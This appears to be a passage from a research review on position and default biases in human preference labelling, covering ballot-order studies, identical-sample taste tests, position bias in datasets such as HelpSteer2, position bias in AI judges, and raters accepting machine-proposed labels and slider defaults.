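A ballot paper is a written list, so satisficing should help the candidate at the top. California provides an unusually good test because officials draw letters of the alphabet at random to decide the order of names in statewide races. The first of 80 districts uses this order, and in each later district the name at the top moves to the bottom. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) used the lottery to study 473 candidates in 80 races between 1978 and 2002.

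They estimated how many percentage points a candidate gained by coming first instead of anywhere else on the ballot:

| Candidate | General election | Primary |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republican | -0.06 | 2.16 |
| Libertarian | 0.23 | 6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

Being listed first on the ballot had no detectable effect for Democrats and Republicans in general elections, although the margins of error don't rule out an effect of about one point. In primaries, where candidates compete for a party's nomination, candidates of both parties gained about two points. Ho and Imai attribute the difference to party labels. A voter who knows nothing about the candidates for state treasurer can still vote for the Democrat, but in a Democratic primary every candidate has that label. Nonpartisan candidates gained even in general elections, but the only nonpartisan office in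 the data was the state's superintendent of education. Their gain may have come from the missing label or from the office's low profile.

These comparisons fit the idea that order matters more when voters have less information. But Ho and Imai's theory implies larger effects for lesser-known offices, and they found no detectable differences between offices in general elections. In primaries, the effects seemed somewhat larger for the major offices.

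The same study also overturned a finding by Krosnick and two colleagues that George W. Bush gained more than nine points in California in 2000 where he was listed first on the ballot rather than last. Ho and Imai found almost the same pattern in the share of registered Republicans, which ballot order could not have affected. One draw had fixed the order for all 80 districts, and Bush happened to be listed first in some strongly Republican ones. When they compared first place with all other places, his gain fell to about one point and was no longer statistically significant. A similar error could arise in a labelling project that alternates the order of responses on a fixed schedule if its prompts also follow a regular pattern.

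Local elections offer more contests with little-known candidates. In *Alphabet Soup*, Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025) analysed more than 29,000 nonpartisan local elections in California between 1995 and 2021. Candidates at the top of the ballot received 33 per cent of the vote on average, compared with 22.9 per cent for the others. Most of this gap arises because crowded contests have smaller vote shares and more candidates below first place, which lowers the average for those candidates. After adjusting for the number of candidates, the researchers estimated that being listed first adds 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

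The benefit was largest for low-profile offices such as clerk, treasurer and school board member, while for mayors it was smaller and not statistically significant. This supports the prediction that failed in the statewide races. Freeder and colleagues also expected a larger benefit in presidential election years, when many people turn out for national contests and know little about the local ones. They estimated 1.5 points in those years and 1.1 when local elections took place separately, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.12).

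Together, the two studies moderately support the idea that less knowledge means more bias. Neither measured what individual voters knew, and contests with obscure candidates differ from prominent ones in other ways, including the number of candidates listed. Voters can also leave a contest blank, so the results may exclude some of the least certain people.

### Choosing between identical samples

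Taste tests can go further by removing the difference between the options. In *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2003), more than 2,000 people compared samples that were as close to identical as the researchers could make them. In the experiments with potato chips and a single "no preference" option, only about 30 per cent of the American participants chose that option, and the rest stated a preference. Korean participants chose "no preference" even less often.

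Most participants in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs* also preferred one of two identical samples, though slightly fewer did so when they rated how much they liked each sample. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) note in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* that this proportion can vary with the type of product.

People can state preferences that have no basis without biasing the overall result. Earlier taste tests had suggested that typically 40 per cent of people choose one sample, 40 per cent choose the other and 20 per cent say they have no preference. The 80 per cent who choose a sample have no basis for their choice, but their choices cancel out. Jeon and colleagues did not always find this split. Whether people favour the first sample is a separate question from whether they admit to having no preference.

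In *Order in Choice*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009) looked at whether tasting order affects which wine people choose. They told 142 people in Ontario that they would taste different local wines, then gave each person the same wine two, three, four or five times. Each person then had to name a favourite. Of the 32 people who tasted two samples, about 70 per cent chose the first. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twenty, so this result alone is not strong evidence. But the first sample also beat the second and third in the longer sequences.

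The wine tasters leaned far more heavily toward one position than the telephone respondents did. Tasters chose the first of two wines nearly 40 percentage points more often than the second, while telephone respondents chose the last option they heard only about two points more often than the first. Most Gallup respondents probably had some opinion about the question, whereas the tasters had no real difference to judge. This would fit a bias that grows with uncertainty, but the two tasks differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove it. The wine experiment did not include a condition with clearly different wines, so it did not test this directly.

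With two or three samples, people who scored higher on a wine questionnaire favoured the first more strongly than people who scored lower, so knowledge about wine did not reduce the bias as expected. Only 13 of the more knowledgeable people tasted two samples, so the difference is uncertain. In sequences of four and five, the knowledgeable tasters also favoured the last sample. Mantonakis and colleagues suggest that these tasters kept comparing each new wine with their current favourite. If a new wine has a 30 per cent chance of winning each comparison, the last one ends up as the favourite 30 per cent of the time, however long the sequence. The first has to win every comparison, so its chance falls from 70 per cent with two wines to about 24 per cent with five.

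Outside the laboratory, the direction of order effects varies. Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues, in *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky*, examined records of 136 tastings with seven whiskies each and found that people rated the last one highest. Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025), in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, found that the judges on *The Great British Bake Off*, a television baking competition, favoured the first dish in blind tastings. Order can clearly influence even experts, but the whiskies and dishes differed in quality, and these comparisons do not isolate the judgements on which people were unsure.

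### What carries over to paid raters?

Paid raters also respond to how a task is presented. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), 917 raters from the online platform Prolific labelled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, using randomly assigned layouts. Raters who judged their whole batch for hate speech and then for offensive language called 33.5 per cent of the tweets hate speech and 54.4 per cent offensive. Those who did the tasks in the opposite order called 31.8 per cent hate speech and 59.0 per cent offensive.

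Both labels were rarer when they came second, and the difference for offensive language was clearly larger than chance would explain. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as a possible reason for weaker results from second batches, much as order effects grew late in the longer Gallup interviews. The experiment did not record which tweets left a rater unsure. The size of such effects also varies between studies. In an earlier study, raters who switched between the two questions marked 46.6 per cent of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3 per cent when it came second. With a similar layout in the 2023 experiment, the figures were 29.6 and 28.2 per cent.

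Raters probably give unstable answers too, as survey respondents do. In PluriHarms, the dataset in which 100 raters scored prompts for harm from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that 91 raters had scored at least one pair of prompts with similar meanings 15 or more points apart. Some of these gaps may reflect real differences between the prompts, and none of them shows that raters lean in a particular direction.

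Since order effects are linked to difficulty, it is reasonable to look for bias in preference labels where the comparisons are difficult. Long technical responses are hard to judge, especially for a rater with little background knowledge, and a rater may compare hundreds of pairs. But paid raters can reread both responses and risk losing work if they are careless, whereas a survey respondent usually answers once and faces no penalty.

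The direction of the bias is harder to predict. Raters read the responses, so the theory of written lists predicts that they will favour the first. But that theory applies best to long lists of short options, and raters usually compare only two responses, each of which may be several paragraphs long. A rater who reads them one after the other may remember the second better, like a telephone survey respondent who has just heard the last option. A rater who forms a firm impression of the first response may instead judge the second against it, as the wine tasters seem to have done.

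Raters who can't judge the surgery question might choose by length, confident wording or neat formatting, much as voters can choose by party label. Their preference labels would then show no position bias, just as general elections showed none for the major parties, even though these raters would know no more about lung surgery than raters who choose by position.

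## Do raters favour the first or the second response shown?

Studies that checked human preference labels for position bias have mostly found little or none, and they disagree about its direction. Five studies from 2023 to 2025 looked at people comparing AI responses. The best sign that position bias is stronger when two responses are close in quality comes from HelpSteer2-Preference, a 2024 NVIDIA dataset, but NVIDIA's researchers could not rule out that the better response was shown second more often.

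### The second response in HelpSteer2

Three to five raters compared each pair of responses in this dataset. Wang and colleagues report that Response 2 won 41.6 per cent of the tasks and Response 1 won 36.5 per cent. In the remaining 21.9 per cent, the raters' combined verdict rounded to zero. Most of the difference comes from slight preferences:

| Combined verdict | Response 1 wins | Response 2 wins | Share of wins going to Response 2 |
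|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 14.8% | 18.5% | 55.6% |
| Better or much better | 21.7% | 23.1% | 51.6% |
| All tasks with a winner | 36.5% | 41.6% | 53.3% |

The second row and the last column are calculated from the published percentages. About 7,100 tasks had a winner, so chance alone would almost never produce a share of 53.3 per cent and would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between 55.6 and 51.6 per cent. For comparison, the last option in the Gallup telephone surveys received about 51.1 per cent of the answers.

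We would expect these results if unsure raters tend to pick the response they read last and call it "slightly better". Wang and colleagues mention such a recency bias as one possible explanation. The other is that stronger models may have written Response 2 more often than Response 1.

The dataset's helpfulness scores seem to support the second explanation. Before choosing a winner, raters scored each response from 0 to 4. Response 2 received the higher score in 39.3 per cent of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9 per cent, which is almost the same imbalance as in the preferences. However, raters gave these scores in the same task, with both responses available, so anything that drew them to Response 2 could also have raised its score.

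A general difference in quality does not easily explain why the imbalance is larger among slight preferences. If Response 2 were a little better on average and the differences in quality followed a bell curve, its advantage should be most visible in the strong verdicts. The combined verdicts run from -3 to 3, with a mean of 0.065 and a standard deviation of 1.72. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation would give Response 2 about 51 per cent of the slight preferences and 53 per cent of the "much better" verdicts. The real data show the opposite pattern. Quality could still explain the imbalance if, for example, the better of two similar models often came second, while in more uneven pairs the better model came first about as often as second.

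Unsure raters are also probably not the main source of the slight preferences. Wang and colleagues dropped tasks in which the three closest verdicts were more than two points apart. Because of this filter and the averaging and rounding, a combined verdict of "slightly better" normally requires that all three raters picked the same response. Many of these tasks probably had a small difference that all three could see. The published percentages do not show which side had the majority when raters were split, so the most doubtful labels are largely missing from the comparison.

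Requiring raters to agree also exaggerates any lean towards one response. If three raters have no opinion and each picks Response 2 51.9 per cent of the time, 55.6 per cent of their unanimous verdicts will favour Response 2. So even if position explained the whole imbalance among slight preferences, each rater's bias could be quite small.

### Studies that balanced the order

Four other studies swapped or randomised the positions, which largely removes quality as an explanation. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) used GPT-4 to write 12 kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions. Some answers were correct, and others had deliberate flaws such as factual errors or bad grammar. They paired every kind with every other kind in both orders, making 5,280 comparisons. A group of 377 raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled the full set.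 Each answer came first as often as it came second, so better answers in second position could not have caused a bias.

The introduction to the 2023 version of the paper describes the crowd raters as almost unbiased about order, but the analysis reports a distinct and notable preference for the first answer. The analysis refers to a chart for this result and gives no percentages in the text. The study is therefore weak evidence that raters favour the first response.

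According to both passages, a separate group of experts preferred the second answer. The 20 experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country and were selected for their command of English rather than their knowledge of the topics. They labelled a sample of only 200 comparisons. Even without ties, a share based on 200 labels has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and the experts declared ties fairly often. Chance may explain some of the difference between the two groups.

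In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023), each of 75 raters compared 15 pairs of AI responses twice, once in each order. On average, they chose the same position both times for 20 per cent of the pairs. This is the larger of the figures for the first and last positions, and Koo and colleagues do not say which position it is for.

If raters chose at random, they would pick the first response twice for roughly 25 per cent of pairs and the last response twice for another 25 per cent. The 20 per cent figure therefore suggests that they were probably not just guessing, but it does not measure how much they favoured one position overall. If they chose each position twice for 20 per cent of pairs, they would favour neither overall. If they chose only one position twice, and did so for 20 per cent of pairs, that position would receive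 60 per cent of all choices.

The same problem affects order consistency, which Ghafouri and colleagues define as the share of pairs for which a rater gives the same answer in both orders. They treat low consistency as a sign of satisficing or of anchoring (relying too heavily on whatever came first). But a rater who tosses a coin each time will be consistent on only about half of the pairs, without favouring either position. Low consistency shows that a rater's choices are unstable, but researchers also need to know which position the rater tends to choose to find the direction of any bias.

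Raters in *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) showed no particular preference for the first or second response. They compared AI responses in ten Indian languages on a smartphone, with three raters for each comparison. The researchers repeated almost 2,000 of the comparisons, about a tenth of the total, with the order of the responses swapped. On average, the majority verdict stayed the same more than 90 per cent of the time.

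Even with high consistency, the raters could have a bias as large as the one in HelpSteer2. If 10 per cent of verdicts went to the same position regardless of content and the rest split evenly, that position would win 55 per cent of the time. The even split between the two options is better evidence against such a bias. But the raters could declare a tie and had to record a spoken reason for each choice. The models also ranged from GPT-4o to small open models that performed poorly in these languages, so many comparisons were probably easy. A forced choice between two strong models might produce a larger bias.

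The most recent of the five studies, *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), also found no bias. It recruited 300 people through Prolific and gave each ten pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The interface placed the two responses side by side, in random positions, and raters had to choose the more helpful one. They showed no statistically significant preference for either position (chi-square 0.29, p = 0.593).

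After exclusions, about 2,940 labels remained. If the researchers tested all of these against an even split, their result implies shares of about 50.5 and 49.5 per cent for the two positions. If the labels are independent, the true share for the position slightly ahead could plausibly be anywhere from about 49 to 52 per cent, so a bias as large as the overall 53.3 per cent in HelpSteer2 is unlikely.

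The study also tracked how people read by blurring the text until a rater moved the mouse over it. Raters returned to at least one part of the prompt or responses in 54 per cent of trials. Of those who did, 74.0 per cent went back last to the response they eventually chose. Someone who rereads the first response before deciding has no reason to remember the second one better. This may be why raters do not behave like telephone respondents, who usually hear each option once. The unusual interface may have made people read more carefully than they would in ordinary labelling work.

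The results are easier to compare side by side:

| Study | Raters and labels | How the study handled order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Aji, 2023 (crowd) | 377 raters, 5,280 labels | Every pair in both orders | Almost unbiased, or a preference for the first |
| Wu and Aji, 2023 (experts) | 20 raters, 200 labels | A sample of the same comparisons | A preference for the second |
| Koo and colleagues, 2023 | 75 raters, 2,250 labels | Each rater saw both orders | Same position twice for 20% of pairs, direction not given |
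| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | About 9,100 tasks, usually 3 to 5 raters each | Better responses may have come second more often | 53.3% of wins for the second |
| Watts and colleagues, 2024 | 21,690 comparisons, 3 raters each | Balanced positions, about a tenth repeated in reverse | No clear preference, over 90% consistent |
| de Langis and colleagues, 2025 | 300 raters, about 2,940 labels | Random positions | No detectable preference |

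The evidence does not show that raters generally favour either the first or the second response. In the studies that give enough detail to judge, the average bias is at most a few percentage points. Individual raters may still have stronger biases that cancel out in the average, as some participants did in the experiments on faint visual patterns.

The answer options may also affect which side raters favour. HelpSteer2 had no tie option, although raters could mark both responses as invalid. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models, people can declare a tie or say that both answers are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters declared a tie 19.0 per cent of the time and rejected both answers 17.1 per cent of the time. The study is about how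 strict voters are, not which side they favour, but voters picked no winner more than a third of the time, and a forced choice would have turned many of those votes into preference labels.

### How do AI judges compare?

Developers often replace human raters with an AI judge, a language model that picks the best response. Position bias is easy to measure in these judges because a second request with the responses swapped costs very little, and the first answer does not affect the second.

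Early AI judges often had much larger biases than people. Koo and colleagues tested 16 language models in 2023 with the same kind of comparison they gave to human raters. The open model Falcon chose the first response in both orders for 74 per cent of pairs, while Alpaca, also open, chose the last in both orders for 82 per cent. GPT-4 was much more balanced, with 17 per cent for the first and 6 per cent for the last. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that GPT-4's bias was more noticeable when the two models being compared performed about equally well and almost disappeared when one was much better, though it tested this on only three pairs of models.

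The effect of position also seems to depend on the kind of question. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested models that work through a problem before answering. They favoured the response shown last on human preference data, but position affected them much less on questions with factual answers. This fits the idea that position matters more when the content does not make one response clearly better.

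More recent models vary widely in how often they choose the second response. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) asked three models to judge 27,734 pairs in random order, after removing prompts with an objectively correct answer. GPT-5.1 chose the second response 53.1 per cent of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2 per cent. The figures for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash are no larger than the 53.3 per cent in HelpSteer2, so AI judges are not always more biased than human data appear to be.

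In the same dataset, the human choices split almost exactly evenly between the two positions. This doesn't show whether people have a position bias, because Wedgwood and colleagues assigned the positions at random after people had voted, which removed any link between the original positions and people's choices.

Other tests from 2026 found larger effects, and in different directions. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29, which chance could easily explain. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model had to choose one of four images. The researchers placed every image in every position once, so a model with no position bias would have chosen each position 25 per cent of the time. The Qwen model chose the first position in 52.5 per cent of cases.

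The effect can also be small when there are more than two options. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), AI judges ranked five responses from best to worst. A response came top 17.9 to 22.4 per cent of the time, depending on its position. An even split would be 20 per cent.

Even strong models can give a different verdict when two answers swap places. In two experiments from *mimeo* (2026), Claude Opus 5 gave the same verdict on the quality of two answers in both orders 54 per cent of the time in the first and 75 per cent in the second. For Grok 4.6, the figures were 70 and 60 per cent. The judges could declare ties, so some of the changes were probably between a tie and a win. The figures do not show which position the models favoured.

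Researchers now routinely show AI judges each pair of responses in both orders. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), for example, keeps a preference only if the judge picks the same response both times, and otherwise picks the winner at random. Doing the same with people means paying for a second judgement, and a rater may remember the first one.

### Does uncertainty make the bias stronger in people?

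To test whether position affects preference labels more when raters are unsure, a study would need to randomise the order of the responses and compare unsure choices with confident ones. The studies that balanced the order report position results only for all comparisons together. HelpSteer2 separates slight preferences from stronger ones but does not reliably control for order.

Some evidence supports reading slight preferences as a sign of doubt. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of AI responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on cases where people had called one response much better. People with a slight preference evidently often lacked a settled view, but their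 labels can be inconsistent without favouring the first or the second response shown.

The result from de Langis and colleagues might seem to count against a link between uncertainty and position bias. Agreement between their raters was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, so many of the pairs must have been difficult or a matter of taste. Yet the raters as a group did not favour either position.

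The study makes a large bias across all labels unlikely, but unsure raters could still have a substantial one. Suppose one label in five came from an unsure rater and everyone else ignored position. If the true overall share for one position were 52.3 per cent, near the top of the range the data allow, unsure raters would choose that position 61.5 per cent of the time. If only one label in ten came from an unsure rater, the figure could be as high as 73 per cent.

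The recorded reading paths could help show whether position influences unsure raters. In 17.7 per cent of trials, raters went back and forth between the two responses, which De Langis and colleagues interpret as a sign of indecision. This was more common among raters who disagreed with each other. If position does influence unsure raters, the bias should be larger in the back-and-forth trials than in the rest. De Langis and colleagues do not make that comparison in their published test.

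*The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (White and Peek, 2025) provides some of the clearest evidence that position matters more in difficult choices. White and Peek paid 30 people in Baltimore to compare Hubble Space Telescope images. Each page showed a row that always began with a reference image, followed by several others in random positions, and the reviewers picked those that looked similar to the reference. Across about 845,000 reviews, they chose images placed near the reference more often than images further along the row. The nearest image was also the first one after the reference that a person reading from left to right would see.

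The images became more alike with each of the project's three phases, and the bias became stronger. White and Peek suspect that the bias occurs when a reviewer decides that none of the options is better than the others. An unsure rater is in a similar position, although the reviewers did not record their doubts.

The increase in bias may have more than one cause, because the phases also differed in other ways. In the first, reviewers marked every similar image in a set of 15. In the second, they picked the most similar of six images, and in the third, the most similar of three. The layout also changed between the second and third phases.

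White and Peek also hid a copy of the reference image among the options on some pages, so that those pages had a right answer. Accuracy fell from 96.3 per cent in the first phase to 84.7 per cent in the third, and it also varied with the copy's position. When reviewers chose the wrong image, it was usually one that looked very much like the reference.

These results make it plausible, but do not establish, that position has more influence on raters who cannot tell which of two AI responses is better. The reviewers were comparing pictures, and their preference for the nearest image does not predict whether a rater reading two long texts will favour the first or the second. For preference labels, the main direct hint is still that 55.6 per cent of HelpSteer2's slight preferences favoured the second response, which could reflect better second responses as well as position.

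## Do unsure raters accept the label they are offered?

Raters often accept labels that a machine proposes, including wrong ones, but it is unclear whether they do so more when unsure. The largest experiment on the subject included two very hard items. Most raters accepted a wrong label on one and rejected a correct label on the other.

A default is the answer that takes a rater the least work to give. In labelling tasks it has three common forms:

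- **A proposed label.** A machine suggests an answer, and the rater accepts or corrects it. This is called pre-annotation.
- **A pre-set control.** A button or slider already marks an answer when the page opens, and that answer stands unless the rater changes it.
- **The quickest way out.** Nothing is marked in advance, but one answer ends the item while the others bring more work.

On the surgery question, for example, a labelling tool could mark the model's answer as better before the rater has read anything. A layperson who can't judge the answers would then have a reason to leave the mark alone. If the tool instead asked for a written explanation from anyone who calls an answer misleading, the layperson would have a reason not to object.

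### Checking a machine's figures

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 American raters a proposed label and a quick way to finish the task. The raters were asked to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each page showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 covers those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers others along its value chain, such as business travel. Raters marked each figure correct or incorrect, and rules at the bottom of the page explained which figures counted.

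The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. Every rater saw the same ten tables. The first three set expectations, and only the other seven counted towards the results. The suggestions were wrong for four of those seven tables and right for the other three.

The experiment had a 2x2x2 design, which means that it varied three things independently and gave each of them two versions:

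- Half of the raters had to type the right value whenever they marked a figure incorrect. The others only had to mark it.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the raters could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate tenth.

Requiring raters to type a correction moved their answers towards the suggestion. They marked fewer figures incorrect, which meant they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Accuracy was 68 per cent with the requirement and 66 per cent without it (p = 0.028), but a regression that adjusted for raters' demographics, attitudes and speed found no difference.

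That balance depends on how many suggestions are wrong. A rater who accepted all seven would score 43 per cent, and one who rejected all seven would score 57 per cent. If every suggestion had been wrong, accepting more of them would have lowered accuracy.

Neither the early errors nor the bonus had a clear effect. The first result is surprising if raters accept suggestions because they think the machine is usually right, since three errors in a row should weaken that belief. Beck and colleagues suggest that raters may have arrived with firm views about AI, or may have judged each table on its own. The bonus may have failed because it was small, or because raters were already doing their best on a difficult task.

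Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the raters had answered a short survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate, although sceptical raters rejected more correct figures.

Scepticism helped partly because most of the suggestions that counted were wrong. Suppose a sceptical rater catches 75 per cent of wrong suggestions and rejects 30 per cent of correct ones, while a trusting rater catches 60 per cent and rejects 20 per cent. If four in seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic is right 73 per cent of the time and the trusting rater 69 per cent. If only one in ten is wrong, the trusting rater does better, at 78 per cent against the sceptic's 71 per cent.

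The experiment shows that extra work changes how often raters accept a suggestion. It had no group that worked without suggestions, so it does not show how much the suggestions changed the labels.

### Did raters accept more on the hardest tables?

Raters caught 82 per cent of mistyped numbers, such as those with two swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or scope. When recognising an error required understanding the rules, they caught only 31 per cent and accepted the wrong figure the other 69 per cent of the time.

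This seems consistent with unsure raters accepting the default. If they could not tell whether the figure was right and accepted it about 70 per cent of the time, they would catch about 30 per cent of such errors and accept about 70 per cent of correct figures that were equally hard to judge.

One table, from a BlackBerry report, tests that prediction. The suggested figure was correct, but to see this a rater had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21 per cent of raters accepted the figure. The published averages imply that they accepted the other two correct suggestions, which were easier, about 90 per cent of the time, if each of the four errors was of a different type.

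Neither a tendency to accept when unsure nor a tendency to reject explains both results. Raters who tended to accept would have done well on the BlackBerry table, and raters who tended to reject would have caught the errors that depended on the rules. Random guessing would have been right about 50 per cent of the time in each case. But most raters were wrong in both cases, and their average acceptance rate across the two was 45 per cent.

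More likely, many raters had a reason for their answer and the reason was wrong. Someone who does not know that there are two ways to count Scope 2 emissions may see a different figure in the table and feel sure, mistakenly, that it is the right one. The experiment did not record confidence, and one table is a small basis for a general conclusion. But the experiment does show that a low rate of catching errors on hard items does not establish that raters accept the default when unsure. Testing for that also requires hard items on which the default is correct.

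### Raters with and without suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared raters who saw a language model's suggestions with raters who worked unaided. The 410 raters gave more than 7,000 labels on tasks where several answers were plausible. Raters who saw suggestions often took them, and their mix of labels differed significantly from that of the unaided group. When the researchers used the assisted labels to grade language models, the models' scores rose, because those labels were closer to the answers such models give.

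The suggestions didn't make raters faster, so saving time doesn't obviously explain why they accepted them. The suggestions did make raters more confident. A rater who was unsure before seeing a suggestion may therefore report being fairly sure afterwards, which makes it harder to find the labels that depended on the suggestion.

An earlier study by a different team had more reassuring results. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked 21 students to sort tweets by their attitude to government measures against the pandemic. Seven students had no suggestions, seven had suggestions from a fixed model, and seven had suggestions from a model that learned from their own labels. On 60 tweets that experts had also labelled, the students without suggestions were right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per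 cent for those with the fixed model and 83 per cent for those with the learning model.

The suggestions clearly helped, but those 60 tweets are a poor test of whether students checked the suggestions before accepting them. The suggestions agreed with the experts on 97 per cent of the tweets for the second group and 94 per cent for the third, so a student who accepted every suggestion without reading the tweets would have scored higher than either group.

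On tweets it had not seen in training, the fixed model was right only 68 per cent of the time, and students corrected many of its mistakes. They changed "comment" to "unrelated" 99 times in the second group. Some of these cases were easy, such as a tweet about Naomi Campbell wearing a protective suit on a trip, which had nothing to do with government policy. A rater can correct a mistake like that and still accept whatever label the model proposes on a tweet that is hard to judge. The acceptance rate stayed at around 70 per cent in both rounds, which suggests that students did not become less critical over time, but it does not show what they did when unsure.

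One student in the third group accepted almost every suggestion and spent less than a second on each tweet. The researchers removed this student's labels, which leaned towards the machine's answers because of inattention rather than doubt.

The same paper reviews earlier studies, mostly of expert raters, that found no clear bias from suggestions. In one of them, a 2010 study by Karën Fort and Benoît Sagot, raters marked words as nouns, verbs and so on. According to Beck, Eckman and colleagues, however, mistakes in that study followed a more regular pattern when raters started from suggestions than when they worked alone. The two findings are compatible, since suggestions may reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones more alike.

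Agreement between raters can't show whether they accept the labels they are offered, because raters who all accept the same wrong suggestion agree perfectly. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), which describes a hate-speech dataset, compared agreement with and without hints from a model. Agreement was 0.59 out of 1 with hints, and 0.57 on a fresh set of 500 items without them. The paper concludes that the hints had a negligible influence. But two groups can agree equally well among themselves and still favour different labels, so the comparison does not rule out a shift towards the hints.

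How a tool presents its suggestion also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied people who used an AI assistant to fact-check AI-written text. It measured over-reliance on items where the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower. Raters tended to rely too much on the assistant's verdict when they also saw its evidence and reasoning, or its confidence. Showing them two outputs with opposing verdicts seemed to reduce the problem. However, these were items the model was unsure about, and raters may have found some of them easy.

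### The answer that ends the item soonest

The typing requirement in the emissions experiment worked much like the follow-up questions that survey respondents try to avoid. In safety work, a tool that asks for the type of harm only after a rater clicks "unsafe" could have the same effect, because clicking "safe" saves a step. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge whether suggestions are right and another group correct the wrong ones, so that neither answer creates more work for the first group.

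Layout can also change the amount of work. In the hate-speech experiment by Kern and colleagues, some raters saw both questions on one screen and could tick "hate speech", "offensive language", both or neither. Others answered the two questions on separate screens for each tweet. Several of the same researchers had compared similar layouts in 2022. The table gives the share of tweets that received each label:

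| Layout | Hate speech, 2022 | Offensive, 2022 | Hate speech, 2023 | Offensive, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 41.3% | 40.0% | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens, hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens, offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 28.2% | 58.5% |

In 2023 the hate speech and offensive language labels were each rarest on the single screen, which needed the fewest clicks. When both labels applied, raters may have ticked one and moved on. But in 2022 the single screen produced the highest share of offensive language, so saving clicks can't be the whole explanation. Raters who see the two labels together may also understand them differently, for example by treating offensive language as a milder alternative to hate speech.

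Kern and colleagues chose some tweets on which three earlier raters had agreed and others on which they had split. If unsure raters are the ones who respond to layout, the differences between layouts should be larger for the tweets that had split raters. The published shares combine all the tweets, so checking this would require separate results for each group.

In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) paid 73 people to write multiple-choice questions about short passages. They treated several patterns as possible signs of low effort, including short working times, copied text and a habit of putting the correct answer first. A combined score for these patterns correlated with the writers' results on puzzles where the intuitive answer is usually wrong. However, a writer who puts the correct answer first has probably just thought of it first, which is different from a rater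 picking the first label on a list because none of them seems clearly right.

### Where the slider starts

A slider needs a starting point unless the designer hides the handle. In *Where Should I Start?*, Liu and Conrad tested several starting points in four web survey experiments with 490 to 3,744 people each. On scales with 101 points, significantly more people answered 25 when the handle started at 25, and the same happened at 50, 75 and 100. On scales with 7 or 21 points, the starting position had no consistent effect.

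Hiding the handle until people clicked the scale removed the default, but more people then left the 101-point questions blank. Some people who leave a visible handle alone may therefore have no answer to give, although others may just be in a hurry. *Slider bars in multi-device web surveys* (Maineri, Bison and Luijkx, 2021) also found that the handle's starting position affected answers, in two surveys of 6,343 and 4,124 students.

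A slider can pull answers towards its starting point even when people must move it to answer. In one study from *Kinesthetic Properties of Response Scales Yield Different Judgments* (Brucks and Levav, 2025), people answered questions on a scale from 1 to 8, half by dragging a slider and half by clicking a button. Both formats started at 0, which was not a valid answer. The average was 4.75 with the slider and 4.95 with the buttons.

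When the slider started on the right, the effect reversed. It disappeared among people who clicked on their answer instead of dragging the handle. Brucks and Levav conclude that people consider each option as they drag past it and stop when one seems acceptable. Across all their studies (22,722 participants), the difference between formats was small, at about 0.15 standard deviations.

Some preference datasets have raters score each response with a slider. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people from 75 countries rate 68,371 responses from 21 language models. Raters placed each response between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 that raters couldn't see. The scores cluster at 50, which Kirk and colleagues attribute to raters not moving the slider, so the handle must have started in the middle.

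There are also spikes at 1 and 100. These may come from strong opinions or from "whipping", the slider experimenters' term for quickly swiping the handle to one end of the scale, as some of their participants did (Stanford, 2025).

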